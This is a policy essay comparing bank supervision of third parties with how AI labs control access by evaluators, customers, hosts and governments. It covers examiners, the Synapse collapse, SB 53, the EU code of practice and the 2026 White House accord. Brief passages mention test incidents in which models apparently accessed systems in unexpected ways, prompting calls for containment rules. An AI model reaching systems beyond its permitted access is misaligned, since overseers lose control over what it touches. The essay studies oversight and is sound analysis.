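Government evaluators depend less on a lab's goodwill because the lab doesn't pay them. They can also often work under secrecy laws and in secure buildings that a small non-profit couldn't afford. OpenAI gave the UK and US government institutes early versions of its o3 model in 2025, and the British institute also received an early version of the safeguards. But OpenAI described this as access it had granted, and a lab that grants access voluntarily can offer less next time.

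Governments have their own interests, and may want their country's labs to do well or want a model's hacking abilities for their spies. Officials may also keep alarming results secret when the public has good reason to know them. The British institute's test incidents in July 2026 show that government evaluators need containment rules too. Non-profit evaluators can publish findings that a government would rather not discuss, but they can't examine some of the secrets that a government can, so a lab is safer using both.

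Banks already admit outside examiners whom they don't manage as suppliers. Federal law lets the OCC's examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs, and Charnock and colleagues cite this provision as a precedent for on-site assessment. The bank doesn't choose the examiners, approve their questions or decide when they leave. It can still require them to wear badges and stop them from entering the vault alone, so security and independence are compatible when the bank has no say over the findings.

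Bank examiners usually keep their reports confidential, but they work for agencies that can order a bank to fix a serious problem. METR and Apollo can't order a lab to do anything, and publication is their main way to make a lab respond. The banking practice is therefore weak support for labs that want evaluators to keep their reports confidential, since that could leave the evaluators with almost no influence.

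An external auditor is a closer match, because the bank hires and pays the firm that checks its accounts. Federal rules for larger banks put a committee of outside directors in charge of the auditor, so that managers don't control the firm reviewing their figures. If the auditor resigns or is dismissed, the bank must tell its regulators why within 15 days. A lab could adopt both rules without waiting for a law. Its board's safety committee would appoint the evaluators, and whenever the lab ended a test early, it would have to give the committee and the evaluator its reasons in writing. Security staff could still cut off a suspicious login at once, but the managers responsible for the release could not quietly end an evaluation that was going badly.

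## Who checks that the controls work

A company can write an excellent policy on third parties and then ignore it. At a bank, directors, internal auditors and government examiners are all supposed to notice if that happens. A lab also has directors, and perhaps auditors, but no government examiner reviews its supplier files.

### Directors, reviewers and records

The 2023 guidance from the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC makes a bank's board of directors ultimately responsible for overseeing third-party risk. Directors decide how much risk the bank will take, read regular reports on the most important supplier relationships, and hold managers accountable if a supplier deteriorates and nobody acts, but they don't vet suppliers themselves.

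The agencies also recommend periodic independent reviews of how the bank manages third parties. Reviewers consider whether the bank finds and controls the risks, whether it has enough skilled staff, and whether anyone who chooses or oversees a supplier has a conflict of interest. A lab could check its sales team for such conflicts, since the manager who approves a customer's early access may also earn a bonus from the deal.

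Reviewers need records, such as the inventory of third parties, due diligence results, contracts and reports to the board. At a lab, a reviewer could pick one evaluator's login and ask who approved it, what that person knew about the evaluator's security, and when the login stopped working. If nobody can answer within an hour, the lab probably isn't following its own policy.

Internal checks depend on senior people being willing to listen. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives called for faster testing.

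### How examiners give the guidance its force

Federal law requires a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners look at how managers oversee third parties. They also test some of the work and discuss weaknesses with the managers and the board. Their findings count towards the bank's rating.

If examiners find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal criticism that they expect the bank to address. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes MRAs as nonbinding but influential. A bank that leaves one unresolved may get a lower rating, which can raise its deposit insurance premiums and delay a merger. If the problem continues, regulators may issue a binding order or a fine. A bank's compliance officer therefore has good reason to treat the guidance's suggestions almost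 as rules.

Examiners can look at only some of a bank's suppliers. Suppose a bank has 400 supplier files, 20 of them have serious gaps, and an examiner reads 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad file is about 65%. But if only one of the 400 suppliers is dangerous, the chance of picking it is just 5%. Random checks can therefore reveal widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single dangerous supplier, so examiners concentrate on the suppliers that the bank has ranked as riskiest. If the bank ranks them badly, examiners may check the wrong ones.

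### Examining the suppliers

A bank's files show only part of what happens at its suppliers. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 therefore lets regulators examine certain work that a bank outsources, such as bookkeeping or data processing, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

The agencies mainly use this power on large suppliers that serve many banks. They can examine a supplier together and share the findings with its client banks, so a small bank may learn things that the supplier would not have disclosed in a questionnaire. The power also covers cloud hosts, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. On 11 September 2026, the day they proposed the new third-party guidance, the agencies also issued a statement on supervising core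 providers' services to community banks, according to the OCC's list of bulletins. The NCUA, which joined that proposal, has long lacked an equivalent power over credit unions' suppliers.

A similar law for AI would have let one team of examiners inspect Irregular's test environment for every lab that used it. Such a law could cover cloud hosts, contractors and hired evaluators, but it would be a poor fit for selected customers, because they may do no work for the lab.

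### The August 2026 rule

The OCC and FDIC have made it harder for examiners to act on weak controls. Their August rule is the first binding regulation to define "unsafe or unsound practice," according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

Some courts had relied on a 1966 description by John Horne, then the chief regulator of savings institutions. It covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. Under the new rule, possible harm is no longer enough. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026) explains that since 2 November, when the rule took effect, an imprudent practice must also be likely to materially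 harm the bank's financial condition, present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund, or have already caused material harm to the bank.

The rule also limits MRAs. Under the 2025 proposal, which the agencies adopted with some changes, an examiner had to show one of three things to issue an MRA: that an imprudent practice could reasonably be expected to cause the same kinds of financial harm, that it had already harmed the bank, or that the bank had violated a banking law. For anything less, examiners could offer an "observation", which they could not treat like an MRA. On the day the OCC issued the final rule, it also proposed a separate rule on MRAs for legal violations.

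Suppose an examiner finds that 200 former employees of a bank's call-centre supplier can still log in to customer records, though none has done so. A breach might cost $20 million, a small sum for a bank that earns $2 billion a year. Unless the lapse breaks a banking law, the examiner may be able to offer only an observation.

Critics of the rule argued that weak policies and procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. In the rule's preamble in the Federal Register (2026), the agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that it didn't match the agencies' own supervisory experience. They also said that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other large banks in March 2023 showed the need to concentrate on material financial risks. Those failures support paying more attention to a bank's finances, but they are weak evidence that supplier controls matter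 less. The critics' argument is stronger for AI labs, because there may be no financial warning before model weights leak, and accounts left open by mistake may be the only sign.

The 2026 proposal would weaken the guidance further by giving examiners fewer specific practices to point to and asking them to consider a bank's reasonable judgment. The practical effect will depend on the examiners. The American Action Forum warns that the August rule may stay "largely theoretical" without internal guardrails and a culture change among supervisors.

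### The collapse of Synapse

The best-known recent failure of third-party oversight at banks came less than a year after the 2023 guidance and involved Synapse, a San Francisco company that connected financial apps to banks. App users' money usually went into a pooled account at a partner bank, and Synapse kept the ledger of how much belonged to each person.

Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In May its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, lost access to Synapse's systems, and more than 100,000 people could no longer reach their money. The apps' customers were owed about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee, former FDIC chair Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than that. Deposit insurance did not cover the gap because no bank had failed.

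The banks had relied on a third party, Synapse, for records of money the banks themselves held. A bank that compared Synapse's ledger with its own balances every day would have had a good chance of spotting a shortfall early. A lab takes a similar risk if the only list of its restricted model's users is on a customer's or cloud host's system.

Examiners had noticed problems. In January 2024, the FDIC ordered Lineage Bank, another Synapse partner, to improve its oversight of financial technology firms and plan for ending its relationships with them. Examinations in 2023 had also found Evolve's risk management for such partnerships inadequate, but the Federal Reserve didn't issue an order against Evolve until June 2024, after customers had lost access to their money. The Federal Reserve said the order was independent of Synapse's bankruptcy.

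The regulators can fairly reply that their examiners identified the right weakness at Evolve, and that the public sees only failures. MRAs are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the suppliers that banks dropped or improved because an examiner complained. But that confidentiality also makes it hard to prove that the system works. The 2023 guidance covers every bank the three agencies supervise, so there is no obvious comparison group either.

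Synapse is hard to fit under the new financial test because much of the loss fell on the apps' customers. Regulators could argue that customers' lawsuits also threaten a bank's finances, but they would have to show that material harm was likely before Synapse collapsed.

### The complaint about box-ticking

Banks, by contrast, say that examiners demand a lot of paperwork and still miss what matters. Winthrop & Weinstine's *Regulators Raise the Bar* describes years of complaints about inconsistent findings, a growing number of MRAs, and expectations with no clear link to financial risk or the law. The Consumer Bankers Association made a similar complaint about third-party supervision in its 2026 report. The burden is greatest for small banks. Several commenters on the 2021 draft guidance said that such banks may lack the resources to vet suppliers thoroughly, and should have some form of safe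 harbour.

The trade groups have an interest in lighter supervision, but the Synapse case partly supports their complaint. A complete file on Synapse, with a signed contract and an audit report, would not have shown whether the ledger was right. The better remedy is for examiners to spend more time testing controls and less time reading documents. For example, an examiner could choose 50 app customers at random and ask the bank to show where their money is. The August rule reduces the pressure for paperwork, but it also makes it harder for examiners to act on what such a test finds unless the bank's finances are at stake.

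The agencies justify the August rule by arguing that supervisors have limited time and that clear standards help a bank's directors concentrate on the most serious problems. That makes sense for an industry with thousands of banks and a long history of examination, but labs have almost no outside supervision to cut back.

### What labs have to do

Labs do have some duties of their own. The table compares the main ones with what this means for outsiders' access.

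| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | State law, in force since January 2026 | Binding law, with a voluntary code for complying with it | Voluntary |
| Covers outsiders' access? | Partly, mainly theft of unreleased weights | Yes, for weights, contractors and evaluators | Not directly |
| Who checks | State attorney general | European Commission | An auditor the lab hires, and its board |
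| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", which would include a cloud host's employees and contractors. The framework must also explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

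But the lab writes most of the detail in its framework. If the framework describes how the lab encrypts weights but leaves out contractors' logins, the state has little basis for acting when a contractor shares a password. An earlier version of the bill included a requirement for independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed it.

The law's reporting duty is also narrow. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The group that gained access to Mythos in April 2026 used the model but is not known to have copied its weights or hurt anyone, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the incident under that provision. A lab with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so a fine of that size for a single violation would matter much less than the publicity.

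The European Union's rules go much further. The safety and security chapter of its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models. A lab following it states which attackers it aims to stop, including insiders. The lab then protects unreleased weights with measures such as encryption, limits on who can reach them, and background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or change them. It may choose other measures that achieve the same aims. The lab would have to decide whether its host's employees count as insiders, the question on which Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed.

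The code also calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases, with exceptions such as when a lab has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Under the code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is longer than the longest continuous pre-release outside test that OpenAI described in 2025. A lab should report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody is hurt.

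The code is weaker on selected customers because most of its security measures concern the weights. A lab can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission can still ask for access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Such an evaluation is the closest thing a lab faces to a bank examination, but it would also give another group of outsiders access to the model.

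### The White House accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which host several labs' models, are not among the six. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Duball reports that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

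The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to several on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it owns.

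The board committee is sensible and resembles the banking guidance. But the auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have little to audit against. Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. Each lab also chooses its own auditor, which creates problems of independence.

None of the published commitments directly covers outsiders' access. The controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That description fits the incidents at Irregular and the British institute fairly well, but it doesn't cover a contractor who lends someone a password. A lab could meet every deadline without knowing how many outsiders can use its newest model.

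Labs could close part of this gap voluntarily by asking the auditor to test third-party access as well. The auditor might pick 30 accounts from the access logs and find out who uses each one and whether that person still needs it. Each lab would also have to list the auditor as a third party, since a firm that checks all the lab's controls will learn which ones are weak.

### When the government chooses the users

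The US government also examines some models before release. According to EY, the administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models. An executive order later formalized such reviews. A draft had allowed the government 90 days, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that President Trump cut this to 30 in the signed version after industry objected.

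In June the government went beyond testing and issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5. Access later returned only for approved "trusted partners", so officials were now deciding who could use a restricted model, as the lab had done before.

A government may know things about a customer that a lab doesn't, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. It can also stop a lab that wants the money from selling a dangerous model to a careless buyer. But government approval doesn't secure the customer's accounts, and a lab may check a customer less carefully if it assumes the government has already checked. An official might also approve or reject a company for political reasons, and outsiders could not easily tell.

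Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* relays a report that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. It also argues that a developer should receive written reasons for a restriction, a way to have it lifted, and an appeal to another authority. Banks have more protection than AI developers. A regulator must give a bank notice of the charges and a hearing before imposing an ordinary cease-and-desist order that the bank hasn't agreed to. In an emergency, the regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, but the bank has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. A similar arrangement for AI would let the government stop dangerous access the same day but require it to defend its decision soon afterward.

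### Whether banks' duties reach the labs that supply them

Banks are also large customers of AI labs, so bank supervision might reach labs indirectly. On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, which helps its examiners assess how banks use AI. Its sixteen components include third-party and vendor risk.

The OCC's framework is for examiners. It creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners are to assess AI under existing risk categories, such as operational risk and compliance, rather than as a separate category.

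The OCC suggests that a bank may rank its uses of AI by their possible consequences, the system's power to act, and the amount of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists whether a decision is reversible and how broad the system's permissions are. This approach would suit labs well, as they could assess each outsider's access by much the same factors.

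These considerations affect a lab only through its bank customers. A bank might ask how the lab protects customer data, whether it will give notice before changing a model, and what happens during an outage. The lab may answer, negotiate or refuse, and the bank remains responsible for its choice.

The Bank Service Company Act could give regulators a more direct route. If a lab's model does bookkeeping or similar work for a bank, regulators could argue that the Act lets them examine that work. Even then, the examination would concern the service to the bank, as oversight does under the EU and UK regimes for critical providers. Examiners might ask who at the lab can read the bank's loan files, and they could test the lab's login system if it protects those files. They would have little reason to ask which evaluator is testing the lab's next model, or who holds a copy of its weights.
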